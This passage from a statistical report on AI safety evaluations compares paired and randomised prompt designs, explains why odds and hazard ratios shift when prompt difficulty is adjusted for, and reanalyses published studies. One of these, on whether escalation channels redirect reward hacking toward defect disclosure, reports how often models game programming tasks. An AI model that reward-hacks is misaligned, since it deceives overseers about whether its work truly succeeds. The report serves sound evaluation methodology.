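| Random, adjusted for a perfect score | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±4.2 | ±3.3 |
| Paired | 500 | 1,000 | ±4.3 | ±3.6 |
| Paired | 1,000 | 2,000 | ±3.0 | ±2.5 |

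Pairing is clearly better when prompts are scarce and responses are easy to get, as is usually the case when experts write the prompts and an AI judge marks the responses.

If prompts are plentiful and each response is expensive to grade, the two designs have similar variance. Random assignment with a perfect score does slightly better, because it samples twice as many prompts and the effect varies between prompts. Its variance is lower by exactly Var(effect given X)/N, where N is the number of responses.

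A score quickly loses that advantage as it becomes less accurate. In the running example, a perfect score removes 20% of the unadjusted variance and pairing removes 16.5%, so a score must achieve more than four-fifths of the perfect score's reduction to beat pairing. If the score is the old version's past harm rate on each prompt, this takes about 11 past responses per prompt. In the variant it takes three, because the old version behaves more consistently there. The easy/hard label was a perfect score in the running example but falls well short in the variant, where pairing 500 prompts gives ±3.6 points and adjusting for the label gives ±4.2.

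The paired design's advantage over the unpaired design has been small in some real datasets and large in others. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied human ratings of machine translations in six datasets. With equal numbers of rated translations, the unpaired design's variance was on average 16% to 181% higher than the paired design's, depending on the dataset. After they adjusted both designs using automatic quality scores, it was still 11% to 167% higher. These scores rated the translations themselves, which a difficulty score must not do. That was valid here because they corrected each system towards its own average score on a larger set of translations, so the correction could not hide a real difference between systems.

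Pairing can also raise the variance if the two sets of scores are negatively correlated, as *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) points out. The scores are negatively correlated in the extreme case from an earlier section, where the new version fails on 20% of the easy prompts and 0.5% of the hard ones. Pairing 500 prompts then gives ±5.0 points, wider than the ±4.7 from random assignment with no adjustment. Two versions of one model are unlikely to differ so much, but a team that has trained the new version specifically on the old one's failures should expect a smaller gain from pairing.

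### Several responses to each prompt

A team that has run out of prompts can still ask each version to answer the same prompt several times. With K responses per prompt from each version, the team averages the outcomes within each prompt before subtracting, and the variance becomes

[E Var(Y₁|X)/K + E Var(Y₀|X)/K + Var(effect given X)] / n

Repetition reduces the noise between responses but leaves the variation between prompts untouched. This is why it cannot replace pairing. In an unpaired analysis, the variation that remains includes all the differences in difficulty. In a paired one, it includes only the differences in the effect. The table shows the 95% intervals for 200 prompts like those in the running example:

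| Responses per prompt from each version | Paired analysis | Unpaired analysis of the same responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.8 | ±7.4 |
| 2 | ±5.0 | ±5.8 |
| 4 | ±3.8 | ±4.8 |
| 8 | ±3.0 | ±4.3 |
| Unlimited | ±2.0 | ±3.6 |

Pairing narrows the interval by 9% with one response per prompt and by 45% with an unlimited number. The benefit grows with the number of responses per prompt because prompt difficulty accounts for more of the remaining variation.

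Latif and colleagues give the same argument for pairing in their main safety test, which compared VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight reasoning model, with several versions they had retrained to be safer. The test used 200 harmful prompts and eight responses to each. One response per prompt had proved too few in two earlier runs. In one, the version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had a harm rate 3 points above the original model's. In the other, with the same models and recorded settings, its harm rate was 5.5 points below. With eight responses per prompt, the difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 1.6.

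The instability came from the models' responses, even though the models were set to always choose the most likely next word. When Latif and colleagues had the judge mark the responses from one of those runs five times, it gave the same verdict every time in almost 99% of cases, so judging the old responses again would not have exposed the problem.

Their own training method lowered the harm rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, a fall of 5.5 points (paired interval 3.5 to 7.6). They computed the interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, keeping every version's responses to a prompt together. If half the variance in outcomes lay between prompts, an unpaired analysis of the same responses would give about ±4.9 points instead of ±2. They trained each version only once, so the interval does not include variation between training runs.

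Wang measured the noise between responses and the variation between questions on tests of correctness, across more than 100,000 pairs of models. After pairing, the noise between responses was usually the larger of the two, so averaging repeated responses could still remove much of the remaining noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, a typical standard error is 6 points for an unpaired comparison with one response per question. Pairing or averaging alone reduces it to 4 points, and doing both reduces it to between 1 and 2 points.

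Repetition is never the most efficient use of a fixed number of responses if new prompts are free. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a related estimate, and the reasoning carries over. With T responses in all, the paired variance is

[2 E Var(Y₁|X) + 2 E Var(Y₀|X) + 2K Var(effect given X)] / T

which is smallest when K is 1. In the running example, 200 prompts with eight responses from each version give the same ±3.0 points as 1,000 prompts with one, but they take 3,200 responses instead of 2,000.

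Using fewer prompts, with more responses to each, loses little precision if the effect hardly varies between prompts. For the fall from 26% to 22%, four responses from each version on 250 prompts give ±3.22 points, and one response from each on 1,000 prompts gives ±3.19. A team that pays experts to write its prompts could therefore save three-quarters of that cost, but it would learn about fewer kinds of request.

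### When to split the prompts anyway

Live traffic and human testing are still good reasons for random assignment, because pairing is either impossible or misleading there.

The other reasons for splitting the prompts between versions look weaker. If grading one answer would affect how a grader judges the other, the team can send the two answers to different graders, chosen at random, and still pair the outcomes by prompt. With a budget of 1,000 answers, the new version answers 500 prompts under either design, so splitting gives no better chance of catching a failure that only the new version has. Splitting covers 1,000 different prompts rather than 500, but this helps only with failures that both versions share.

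### Randomising within matched groups

A team that has to split its prompts can still get some of the benefit of pairing by matching similar prompts before it randomises. Bai (2022), in *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials*, works out the best way to do this when half the units go to each treatment. For prompts, the procedure is:

1. Predict each prompt's harm probability under both versions and add the two together.
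2. Sort the prompts by this sum.
3. Pair each prompt with its neighbour in the list.
4. Toss a coin in each pair to decide which prompt goes to which version.

The sum matters because moving a prompt from the old version's arm to the new one's shifts the comparison in proportion to p₁ + p₀. The move adds p₁ to the new arm's expected number of harmful responses and subtracts p₀ from the old arm's. If two prompts in different arms have the same sum, swapping them doesn't change the expected result.

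Only the ranking of the prompts matters, so a score for the old version is enough if the prompts that are harder for it are also harder for the new one. Bai proves that, in large samples, matching on a poor prediction is no worse than not matching. In simulations based on ten economics experiments, pairing people by their earlier value of the outcome lowered the standard error by 10% on average, and by up to 34%, compared with the experiments' original designs.

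As with stratified randomisation, the usual formulas tend to overstate the standard error, so a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time might give them only 1% of the time. Bai's correction compares neighbouring pairs to estimate how much noise the matching has removed. A simpler option is to match prompts in sets of four and assign two to each version, which gives a direct measure of how much similar prompts vary under the same version. In Bai's simulations with several covariates, tests based on sets of four usually had the right false alarm rate, while tests based on pairs often gave far too few false alarms.

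Matching before the experiment serves the same purpose as adjusting for covariates afterwards. Bai, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Efficiency of Highly Stratified Experiments* that, in large samples, the plain difference between closely matched arms has the lowest variance any standard estimator could reach with the same covariates. Matching also reduces much of Freedman's worry about analysts trying several models, because they have no model to choose after seeing the results. Bai and colleagues note that even a plan written in advance often leaves some modelling choices open.

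The same idea can improve the choice of prompts. Cytrynbaum (2021), in *Fine Stratification of Survey Experiments*, studies experiments that draw their participants from a larger pool, and uses matched groups both to select participants and to assign them to treatment or control. Selecting them this way reduces the noise from variation in the effect, and reduces it more when the pool is big and the covariates predict where the effect is large.

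In a paired design, the team can also fix the numbers of easy and hard prompts in advance. If the 500 prompts in the running example came from a much larger pool that was half easy and half hard, the team could draw exactly 250 of each. This would narrow the interval from ±4.3 points to ±4.1.

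## Why the odds ratio changes when prompt difficulty is added

Every valid analysis of the running example so far has estimated the same fall in the harm rate, 15.75 percentage points, with only the width of the interval differing. But adding prompt difficulty to a logistic regression changes the odds ratio, even with perfectly balanced arms and unlimited data.

The odds ratio changes because adding prompt difficulty switches the estimate from a marginal odds ratio to a conditional one. The marginal odds ratio compares the two versions across the whole population of prompts, while the conditional odds ratio compares them among prompts of the same difficulty. Statisticians call a measure such as the odds ratio non-collapsible because its marginal value can differ from its conditional value even when the conditional value is the same for every prompt and there is no confounding.

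### The same effect in both groups and a smaller one overall

The FDA illustrates the problem with an invented drug trial in which half the patients carry a biomarker. The outcome is treatment success, so an odds ratio above 1 favours the drug.

| Patients | Success on new drug | Success on placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarker-positive | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 |
| Biomarker-negative | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 |
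| All | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 |

The drug multiplies the odds of success by 8 in each group but by only 4.8 in the two groups combined. The combined odds ratio is therefore not a weighted average of the group odds ratios, because any such average would be 8.

The running example has the same structure. On hard prompts the odds of harm fall from 1 to 0.25, and on easy prompts from 0.0204 to about 0.0051, so the odds ratio is about 0.25 for both. Over the whole suite the odds fall from 0.351 to 0.114, an odds ratio of 0.33. A report could correctly state that the new version cuts the odds of harm by 75% or by 67%.

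Many analysts estimate a conditional odds ratio without deliberately choosing to. According to *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026), conditional odds ratios are popular partly because they are convenient, since the coefficients of a logistic regression with covariates are conditional log odds ratios. An analyst who adds a difficulty score only to gain precision therefore also changes the estimand.

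### Averaging over a curve

If the odds ratio is 0.25 for every prompt, a prompt with harm probability x under the old version has this probability under the new one:

g(x) = 0.25x / (1 − 0.75x)

The formula turns 50% into 20% and 2% into about 0.5%. Its graph curves below the straight line joining those two points. At 26%, the old version's overall harm rate, the formula gives 8.1%, but no prompt in the suite has a harm probability of 26%. The new version's overall harm rate is the average of 0.5% and 20%, which is 10.25% and lies on the straight line. Going from 26% to 10.25% is a smaller improvement than going from 26% to 8.1%, so the overall odds ratio is closer to 1.

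Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, call g the characteristic collapsibility function. For a constant risk difference, g(x) is x plus a fixed amount, and for a constant risk ratio it is x times a fixed amount. Both are straight lines, so averaging before or after applying them gives the same answer. But they can fall below 0% or rise above 100%; for example, no version can lower a 2% harm probability by 5 points. The logistic curve has to bend to stay within those limits, and this bend makes the odds ratio non-collapsible.

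The adjusted and overall odds ratios can differ far more than in the running example. Daniel and colleagues describe a trial in which a covariate spreads the subjects' log odds evenly over a range of 20 units. Treatment multiplies every subject's odds by 10, yet the overall odds ratio is only about 1.6. Most subjects' probability of the outcome is so near 0 or 100% that multiplying their odds by 10 hardly changes it.

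If the conditional odds ratio is the same at every level of the covariate, the marginal odds ratio is closer to 1, unless the treatment has no effect or the covariate does not predict the outcome. In those two cases, the odds ratios are equal.

### How risk differences and risk ratios average

As in post-stratification, the overall risk difference is the average of the groups' risk differences, weighted by their shares of the prompts. The overall risk ratio is also an average of the groups' risk ratios, but each group's weight is its share of the outcomes that would occur under the control treatment, as Didelez and Stensrud state in *On the logic of collapsibility for causal effect measures*. Hard prompts account for 96% of the old version's harmful responses, so the overall risk ratio is 0.96 × 0.40 + 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.39. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*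 (2026) therefore calls the log risk ratio collapsible but not "directly collapsible".

Changing the share of hard prompts in the suite shows the difference between the three measures. Both versions behave the same on each kind of prompt in every row:

| Hard prompts | Harm rate, old | Harm rate, new | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 2.5% | −4.3 points | 0.36 | 0.35 |
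| 50% | 26% | 10.25% | −15.75 points | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 45.2% | 18.1% | −27.1 points | 0.40 | 0.27 |

All three measures depend on the mix of easy and hard prompts. The risk difference and risk ratio change with the mix because the effect on those scales differs between easy and hard prompts, and their overall values always lie between the values for the two groups. The odds ratio is 0.25 in both groups, but the overall odds ratio still varies from 0.27 to 0.35. It is furthest from 0.25 when about a fifth of the prompts are hard, and it equals 0.25 if the suite contains only one kind.

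Two teams could therefore test the same two versions on different suites, get different overall odds ratios, and wrongly conclude that the new version's advantage depends on the kind of prompt. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes this problem in meta-analysis, where researchers pool the results of several trials. Two trials, each in a uniform population, can produce the same odds ratio, while a trial in a mixture of the two populations produces one closer to 1.

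### Why this is not confounding

In the running example, adding prompt difficulty changes the odds ratio from 0.33 to 0.25, even though each arm has exactly 250 hard prompts and there is no imbalance to correct. A safety team that saw this change might think that the randomiser had failed, because analysts are usually suspicious of an effect estimate that changes when they add a covariate. Didelez and Stensrud stress that non-collapsibility is a mathematical property of the odds ratio, unrelated to whether there is confounding, so either can occur without the other.

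Suppose the arms were confounded, with 10% hard prompts for the old version and 90% for the new. The overall harm rate would be 6.8% for the old version and 18.1% for the new, even though the new version is safer on both kinds of prompt. This rise of 11.3 points lies outside the range of the two groups' risk differences, −1.5 and −30 points, which proves that the arms differ in difficulty. An overall odds ratio outside the range of the two groups' odds ratios would not prove this, because it can occur even when the arms have the same mix of prompts.

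The distinction between confounding and non-collapsibility matters most for data without random assignment, such as a comparison of September's logs with November's. Researchers often decide whether a variable is a confounder by checking how much the estimate changes when they adjust for it. Daniel and colleagues warn that for odds ratios this change combines both effects. In one of their simulations without randomisation, the unadjusted log odds ratio averaged 1.60 and the adjusted regression coefficient 1.00, a drop of 0.60. The marginal log odds ratio was 0.87, so confounding had raised the unadjusted estimate by 0.73. The drop was smaller than this because non-collapsibility made the adjusted coefficient 0.13 higher than the marginal value.

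### When harm is rare

The odds ratio is almost collapsible if harm is rare for every kind of prompt, because odds are then almost equal to probabilities and risk ratios are collapsible. A low overall harm rate is not enough, since harm may still be common for some kinds of prompt.

Suppose 99% of the prompts in a suite have a harm probability of 0.1% and 1% have one of 50%, for an average of 0.6%. If the new version divides the odds of harm by four on every prompt, the rates become 0.025% and 20%, and the average becomes 0.22%. The conditional odds ratio is 0.25, but the overall odds ratio is 0.37. Because harm is rare overall, the overall odds ratio is close to the overall risk ratio, which is also about 0.37, but this rarity doesn't bring it any closer to the conditional odds ratio.

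The size of the gap depends on R², the share of the variance in harm outcomes that difficulty explains. Suppose a new version lowers every prompt's log odds of harm by a tiny amount d. A prompt with harm probability p then has its probability lowered by p(1 − p)d, so the harm rate m falls by the average, E[p(1 − p)]d. To turn this fall back into log odds, we divide by m(1 − m). The overall log odds ratio is therefore the conditional one multiplied by

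E[p(1 − p)] / [m(1 − m)] = 1 − Var(p) / [m(1 − m)] = 1 − R²

This is the same 1 − R² that determines how much adjustment reduces the variance of the risk difference. Li, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials*, take the result from a 1998 paper by Neuhaus. When the effect is larger, R² changes as the harm probabilities fall. In the running example, R² is 30% under the old version and 10% under the new one. If we take 20% as a typical value, the log of 0.25 shrinks by a fifth, which gives the correct overall odds ratio of 0.33.

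The next table applies an odds ratio of 0.25 to every prompt in this suite and in the three invented suites from the section on common and rare harms.

| Harm probabilities under the old version | Harm rate | R², old version | Overall odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 5%, half at 55% | 30% | 30% | 0.33 |
| 90% at 0.1%, 10% at 9.1% | 1% | 7% | 0.26 |
| 99% at 0.1%, 1% at 50% | 0.6% | 41% | 0.37 |
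| 99% at 0.1%, 1% at 90% | 1% | 81% | 0.72 |

In the last suite, dividing the odds of harm by four lowers the harm rate on the worst prompts only from 90% to 69%. Nearly all the harm comes from those prompts, so the overall harm rate falls by just 28%. A team that reported a 75% cut in the odds of a rare harm would badly mislead readers about how much harm remained.

A difficulty score is most useful in suites where a few identifiable prompts cause most of the harm. The adjusted and unadjusted odds ratios also differ most in these suites.

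### The precision paradox

Robinson and Jewell (1990), in *Some Surprising Results About Covariate Adjustment in Logistic Regression Models*, showed that, contrary to intuition from linear regression, adjusting a logistic regression for a covariate that predicts the outcome makes the estimated effect less precise. Even so, in a randomised study, adjusting increases the power of a test for whether the treatment has any effect.

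The running example shows both results with 1,000 prompts. The first two rows come from logistic regressions without and with the easy/hard label, and the last row comes from standardising the adjusted regression.

| Estimate | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Test statistic | Odds ratio and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, unadjusted | −1.12 | 0.18 | 6.3 | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.46) |
| Conditional, adjusted | −1.39 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.37) |
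| Marginal, adjusted | −1.12 | 0.16 | 6.9 | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.45) |

The test statistic is the size of the log odds ratio divided by its standard error. Adding the label raises the standard error by 11% but moves the log odds ratio 23% further from zero, so the evidence against "no difference" gets stronger.

The standard error rises because log odds are hardest to estimate when the probability is near 0 or 100%. One response gives p(1 − p) of information about the log odds, which is 0.25 for a prompt at 50% and only 0.02 for a prompt at 2%. An unadjusted regression uses the same probability m for every prompt in an arm, which implies m(1 − m) of information per response. The true average of p(1 − p) is smaller, at m(1 − m)(1 − R²). For a small effect, adjustment therefore divides the log odds ratio by 1 − R² but the standard error by only √(1 − R²), so the test statistic rises by a factor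 of 1/√(1 − R²). With an R² of 20%, it should rise from 6.3 to 7.0.

Adjustment therefore saves about the same share of prompts whether the team tests an odds ratio or a risk difference. Li and colleagues turn this into a planning formula for PROCOVA, the method from the section on difficulty scores that adjusts for a prediction trained on past control patients. With logistic regression, a trial that adjusts for the prediction needs (1 − R²) times as many subjects as one that doesn't, for the same power. They calculate R² only from predicted probabilities under the control treatment, so a company can use the formula before its trial starts.

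The formula was checked by simulating 100,000 trials for each of several situations. In the basic case, with 500 patients and an R² of roughly 27%, adjusting for the score raised power from 77.9% to 89.0%. When the score varied more between patients, adjustment raised power from 55.5% to 81.5%. The false positive rate stayed close to 5%. The intervals for marginal effects, including the risk difference and the marginal odds ratio, became about 15% narrower in the basic case.

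In the running example, the formula would underestimate the number of prompts needed. Using the old version's R² of 30%, it would give 700 prompts instead of 1,000 for the same power, but the test statistics in the table imply that about 800 are needed. The formula doesn't account for the label predicting much less of the variance under the new version. Li and colleagues point out that random errors in the score also make the predicted probabilities look more varied than they really are, so a team with a noisy difficulty score should expect a smaller reduction in prompts than the formula gives.

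### Converting to one odds ratio before comparing

The paradox disappears because the two standard errors belong to different odds ratios and so cannot be compared. Daniel and colleagues liken comparing them to weighing an apple against an orange. The tests can still be compared, because both odds ratios are exactly 1 if the version has no effect on any prompt.

Their remedy is to convert the estimates to the same estimand first. For the marginal odds ratio, this means standardisation, which they credit to a 2008 paper by Zhang. The "margins" commands in Stata and R carry it out. In the running example, standardisation reduces the standard error from 0.18 to 0.16 without changing the odds ratio.

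Daniel and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulated trials of 1,000 people. The unadjusted log odds ratio averaged 0.86, with a standard error of 0.16. The conditional log odds ratio averaged 1.00, with a standard error of 0.17, so adjustment appeared to reduce precision. The standardised log odds ratio averaged 0.87, with a standard error of 0.15. Weighting each subject by the inverse of the estimated probability of their treatment, another way to estimate the marginal effect, also gave a standard error of 0.15.

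They therefore object to using "adjusted" and "conditional" as synonyms. "Conditional" describes the quantity being estimated, and an adjusted analysis can estimate either a conditional or a marginal odds ratio. Kahan and colleagues compared unadjusted odds ratios with conditional ones, which is why the gains in power they found do not translate into narrower intervals.

Conversion also helps when two studies adjusted for different things. Dandl and Hothorn (2025), in *Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference*, note that odds ratios conditional on different sets of covariates are not comparable. If one team adjusted for hazard category and another for category and a difficulty score, the second team could average its predictions over the score within each category. Both odds ratios would then be conditional on category alone, though they could still differ if the prompt suites differ.

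Dandl and Hothorn model the outcome and covariates jointly, with the marginal log odds ratio as one of the parameters. They can therefore estimate it directly, rather than fitting a conditional model and converting the result, and still use the covariates to improve precision.

Methods that adjust for covariates and estimate marginal effects can give too many false alarms in small samples or with many covariates. *Randomization-Based Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (Wüthrich, Baillie and Dandl, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a test based on the random assignment itself. The test does not assume that the subjects are a random sample from a larger population. That assumption rarely holds for patients or for safety suites, where experts choose most of the prompts.

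### When every prompt has its own difficulty

Analysts of AI evaluations often use a mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives each prompt its own intercept:

log odds of harm for prompt i = β₀ + β × version + uᵢ

Here version is 0 for the old one and 1 for the new one, and the model assumes that the uᵢ follow a normal distribution with variance σ². The coefficient β compares the two versions on the same prompt, so its odds ratio is conditional on everything that makes the prompt hard, whether or not anyone has measured it. A common approximation converts β to the marginal log odds ratio:

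β_marginal ≈ β / √(1 + 0.35σ²)

The logistic curve is close to the cumulative normal curve Φ(0.588x). Averaging this normal curve over normally distributed intercepts with standard deviation σ gives another cumulative normal curve, stretched horizontally by a factor of √(1 + 0.588²σ²), or about √(1 + 0.35σ²).

In the sycophancy study by Islam and colleagues, the variance between questions was 2.745, so an odds ratio of 0.25 on each prompt corresponds to an overall odds ratio of about 0.37. The approximation works best for harm rates near 50%, because the logistic and normal curves differ in their tails. For a harm rate of 1% and the same variance, the largest possible R² is 7%, and the 1 − R² rule gives an overall odds ratio of about 0.27. The approximation also assumes that the intercepts are roughly normal. For the running example, which has only two kinds of prompt, it gives 0.40 instead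 of 0.33.

A paired experiment can estimate the same-prompt odds ratio without a model of difficulty. When both versions were run on all 1,000 prompts in the previous section, only the new version was harmful on 52 prompts and only the old one on 210, which gives a ratio of 0.25. On a given prompt, the chance that only the new version is harmful is p₁(1 − p₀), and the chance that only the old one is harmful is p₀(1 − p₁). The ratio of these chances is the odds ratio for that prompt. If it is the same for every prompt, the totals have the same ratio, however much the prompts differ in difficulty. The same experiment also gives the overall odds ratio, which is 0.33, apart from rounding, based on about 102 harmful responses from the new version and 260 from the old.

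These odds ratios can be much further apart than 0.25 and 0.33. In the earlier variant, where hard prompts have harm probabilities of 10% or 90% under the old version and 2% or 38% under the new one, the odds ratio depends heavily on what the comparison holds equal:

| Compared among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| All prompts together | 0.33 |
| Prompts with the same easy/hard label | 0.25 |
| Responses to the same prompt | 0.09 |

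The third figure is a weighted average of the odds ratios for the three kinds of prompt (0.25, 0.18 and 0.07). A team could therefore report that the new version cuts the odds of harm by 67%, 75% or 91%, depending on how finely it measured difficulty. Daniel and colleagues point out that if an analysis included every cause of the outcome, the outcome would be fully determined and the conditional odds ratio would be zero or infinite. A model that always gives the same response to the same prompt comes close to this. If the new version fixed some failures and introduced none, the paired odds ratio would be exactly zero, even if most of the failures remained.

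### Odds ratios in published AI evaluations

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest AI study in this report to give marginal and conditional effects side by side. It tests whether scaffolds, programs that control how a model receives and works through a task, change scores on safety benchmarks. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored responses. The outcome is a safe response, so an odds ratio below 1 means the scaffold made the measured behaviour less safe.

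| Configuration | Safe responses | Risk difference | Reported odds ratio | Odds ratio from the overall rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Gringras labels the risk differences as marginal and the odds ratios as conditional, because the logistic regression adjusts for the model and the benchmark. The last column is calculated from the safe rates in the table. For the two small effects, the marginal and conditional odds ratios agree to two decimal places. For map-reduce, which splits each question into parts and combines the answers, the marginal log odds ratio is about 18% smaller than the conditional one. This is roughly what the 1 − R² rule predicts, since the benchmark alone explains 15.1% of the variance in outcomes.

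The regression's 0.64 combines effects that differ in direction between benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the safe rate by about 19 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and raised it by about 7 points on a test of whether models refuse the right requests.

Gringras had registered a mixed-effects model with a separate intercept for each test question, but replaced it with the ordinary logistic regression and corrected the standard errors for repeated questions. This changed what the odds ratio means, because the registered model would have compared configurations on the same question. Its odds ratio for map-reduce would probably have been further from 1. The risk difference does not depend on this choice, because it is the difference between the raw rates.

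Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, analyses one contrast in three ways and shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. Eight models each attempted nine programming problems five times under each condition. The unwanted behaviour occurred in 23.6% of 360 runs at baseline and in 5.3% of 360 runs with the full intervention. The odds ratio here is the baseline odds divided by the intervention odds, so a larger ratio means a bigger improvement.

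| Method | Compared among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-effects regression | Runs of the same model on the same problem | 9.18 |
| Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel | Runs of the same model | 7.04 |
| Generalised estimating equations | All runs together | 5.55 |

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel method calculates one odds ratio from the tables for the separate models. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) fit a regression without separate intercepts and allow for related runs in the standard error. The GEE odds ratio is 5.55, the same as the one calculated from the two overall rates.

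Gomez attributes the gaps to the difference between conditional and marginal effects, and partly to the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel method treating runs of the same model as independent. But assuming independence affects the interval and the p-value, not the odds ratio. The method gives 7.04 because it holds the model fixed but lets the problem vary. The approximate conversion supports this explanation. The mixed model's intercepts have standard deviations of 1.13 between models and 1.07 between problems. Averaging over the problems lowers the odds ratio from 9.18 to about 6.5, and averaging over both models and problems lowers it to about 5.1. Both results are a little lower than the fitted values, as we would expect with an outcome this uncommon.

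The abstract reports the largest of the three odds ratios, 9.2, beside the overall rates of 23.6% and 5.3%. Readers who divide the baseline odds by 9.2 and convert the result to a rate will get 3.3%, not 5.3%. A conditional odds ratio applies to a particular model and problem, so readers can't use it to convert one overall rate into another.

The choice matters less when the groups differ little. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, asked 100 clinicians whether case descriptions were written by AI. The clinicians attributed 14.7% of one kind and 77.8% of another to AI. A GEE analysis grouped by clinician gave an odds ratio of 0.05, the same as the odds ratio calculated from the raw rates. Differences between clinicians accounted for about 8% of the variance in the study's quality ratings. If the same share applied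 to the authorship judgements, a mixed model with an intercept for each clinician would give an odds ratio of about 0.04.

An odds ratio from GEE isn't necessarily marginal, even though statisticians describe the method as "population-averaged", because it is conditional on any other covariates in the regression. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) applies GEE to 87,552 yes-or-no outcomes and includes the difficulty of each database query as a covariate, so any odds ratio from that regression compares queries of equal difficulty. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports a GEE odds ratio of 0.055 from a regression that also includes the model and the dataset, so it is conditional on both. For paired comparisons, the study uses risk differences and McNemar's test, which checks whether the two kinds of disagreement within pairs are equally common. If they are, the paired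 and overall odds ratios are both 1 and the risk difference is zero.

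## Hazard ratios when the outcome is the first failure in many attempts

The harm rates so far have come from single responses, but many safety evaluations repeat a request or continue a conversation and record the attempt or turn at which the model first gives a harmful response. Two versions might both fail on 60% of requests within ten attempts, one mostly at the first attempt and the other mostly at the ninth. Medical trials usually use a hazard ratio to summarise the same kind of outcome, the time until a patient dies or relapses. Like the odds ratio, the hazard ratio is non-collapsible. It can also change from one attempt to the next even when the models and prompts stay the same.

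### Survival curves, hazards and the Cox model

The survival curve S(k) is the share of prompts that a version gets through k attempts without a harmful response. The hazard h(k) is the chance of a first failure at attempt k among the prompts that have not yet failed. Multiplying the chances of getting through each attempt gives the survival curve:

S(k) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(k)]

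If a prompt has not failed when an evaluation reaches its limit on attempts, the team knows only that its first failure would have come later, if at all. Statisticians call such a case censored. For example, *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) compares a base model with a safety-trained version over conversations of up to ten turns. A conversation fails at the first turn that scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3, and it is censored if all ten turns pass. The safety-trained version had the higher survival curve on every part of the benchmark, at both model sizes.

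Those curves come from the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which divides the failures at each turn by the number of conversations still running and multiplies the results as above. If every conversation runs until it fails or reaches the limit, this gives the share that have not failed. The estimator is more useful when some conversations end early, because it still counts them up to that point. But it assumes that they would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the others, which is doubtful in live traffic, where the users who give up may be mostly those whom the model kept refusing.

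The Cox model compares hazards between groups:

h(k) = h₀(k) × exp(β × version)

Version is coded 0 or 1 as before, so h₀(k) is the old version's hazard, which can take any shape, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. The model assumes this ratio is the same at every attempt, which statisticians call proportional hazards.

### How the ratio drifts in a randomised comparison

In a new invented suite, half the prompts are hard and half are easy. At each attempt, a hard prompt has a 50% chance of drawing a harmful response from the old version and a 25% chance from the new one. For easy prompts, the chances are 10% and 5%. The hazard ratio is therefore 0.5 for both kinds of prompt at every attempt. The team assigns the prompts to the versions at random, and each arm starts with equal numbers of hard and easy prompts.

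| Attempt | Hard share of remaining prompts, old | Hard share, new | Hazard, old | Hazard, new | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 36% | 44% | 24.3% | 13.8% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 24% | 38% | 19.4% | 12.7% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 15% | 33% | 15.9% | 11.6% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 9% | 28% | 13.5% | 10.6% | 0.79 |

At the first attempt, the hazard ratio is an ordinary risk ratio and has the right value. After that, hard prompts leave the old version's pool faster, because the old version fails on them more often. By the fifth attempt, the share of hard prompts in the new version's pool is three times that in the old version's. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, work through the same hazards in continuous time and point out that the ratio eventually returns to 0.5, once both pools contain almost only easy prompts. In this example,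 it peaks at 0.81 at attempt six and falls to 0.52 by attempt 20.

Every prompt that remains is exactly as dangerous as it was at the start. The new version's advantage therefore does not wear off with repeated attempts, though a safety team might conclude that it does from the last column. The old version's hazard also more than halves, but the model is not learning to resist.

A Cox model with version as its only covariate averages these ratios, and the average depends on when the evaluation stops. With Breslow's method for handling failures at the same attempt, the model would give a hazard ratio of about 0.53 with a limit of two attempts, 0.59 with five and 0.63 with ten. Two teams could test the same versions on the same prompts and report different hazard ratios only because one allowed more attempts.

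The drift is small if few cases fail. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* describes an invented cancer trial in which treatment halves a yearly hazard of 2.5% in one group of patients and 7.5% in another. If the groups were the same size, the overall hazard ratio would rise only from 0.50 to 0.51 by the fifth year. The drift depends on how many cases have already failed, so even a harm that is rare on any one attempt can produce drift if the evaluation makes hundreds of attempts.

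### Hernán's objection and the defence

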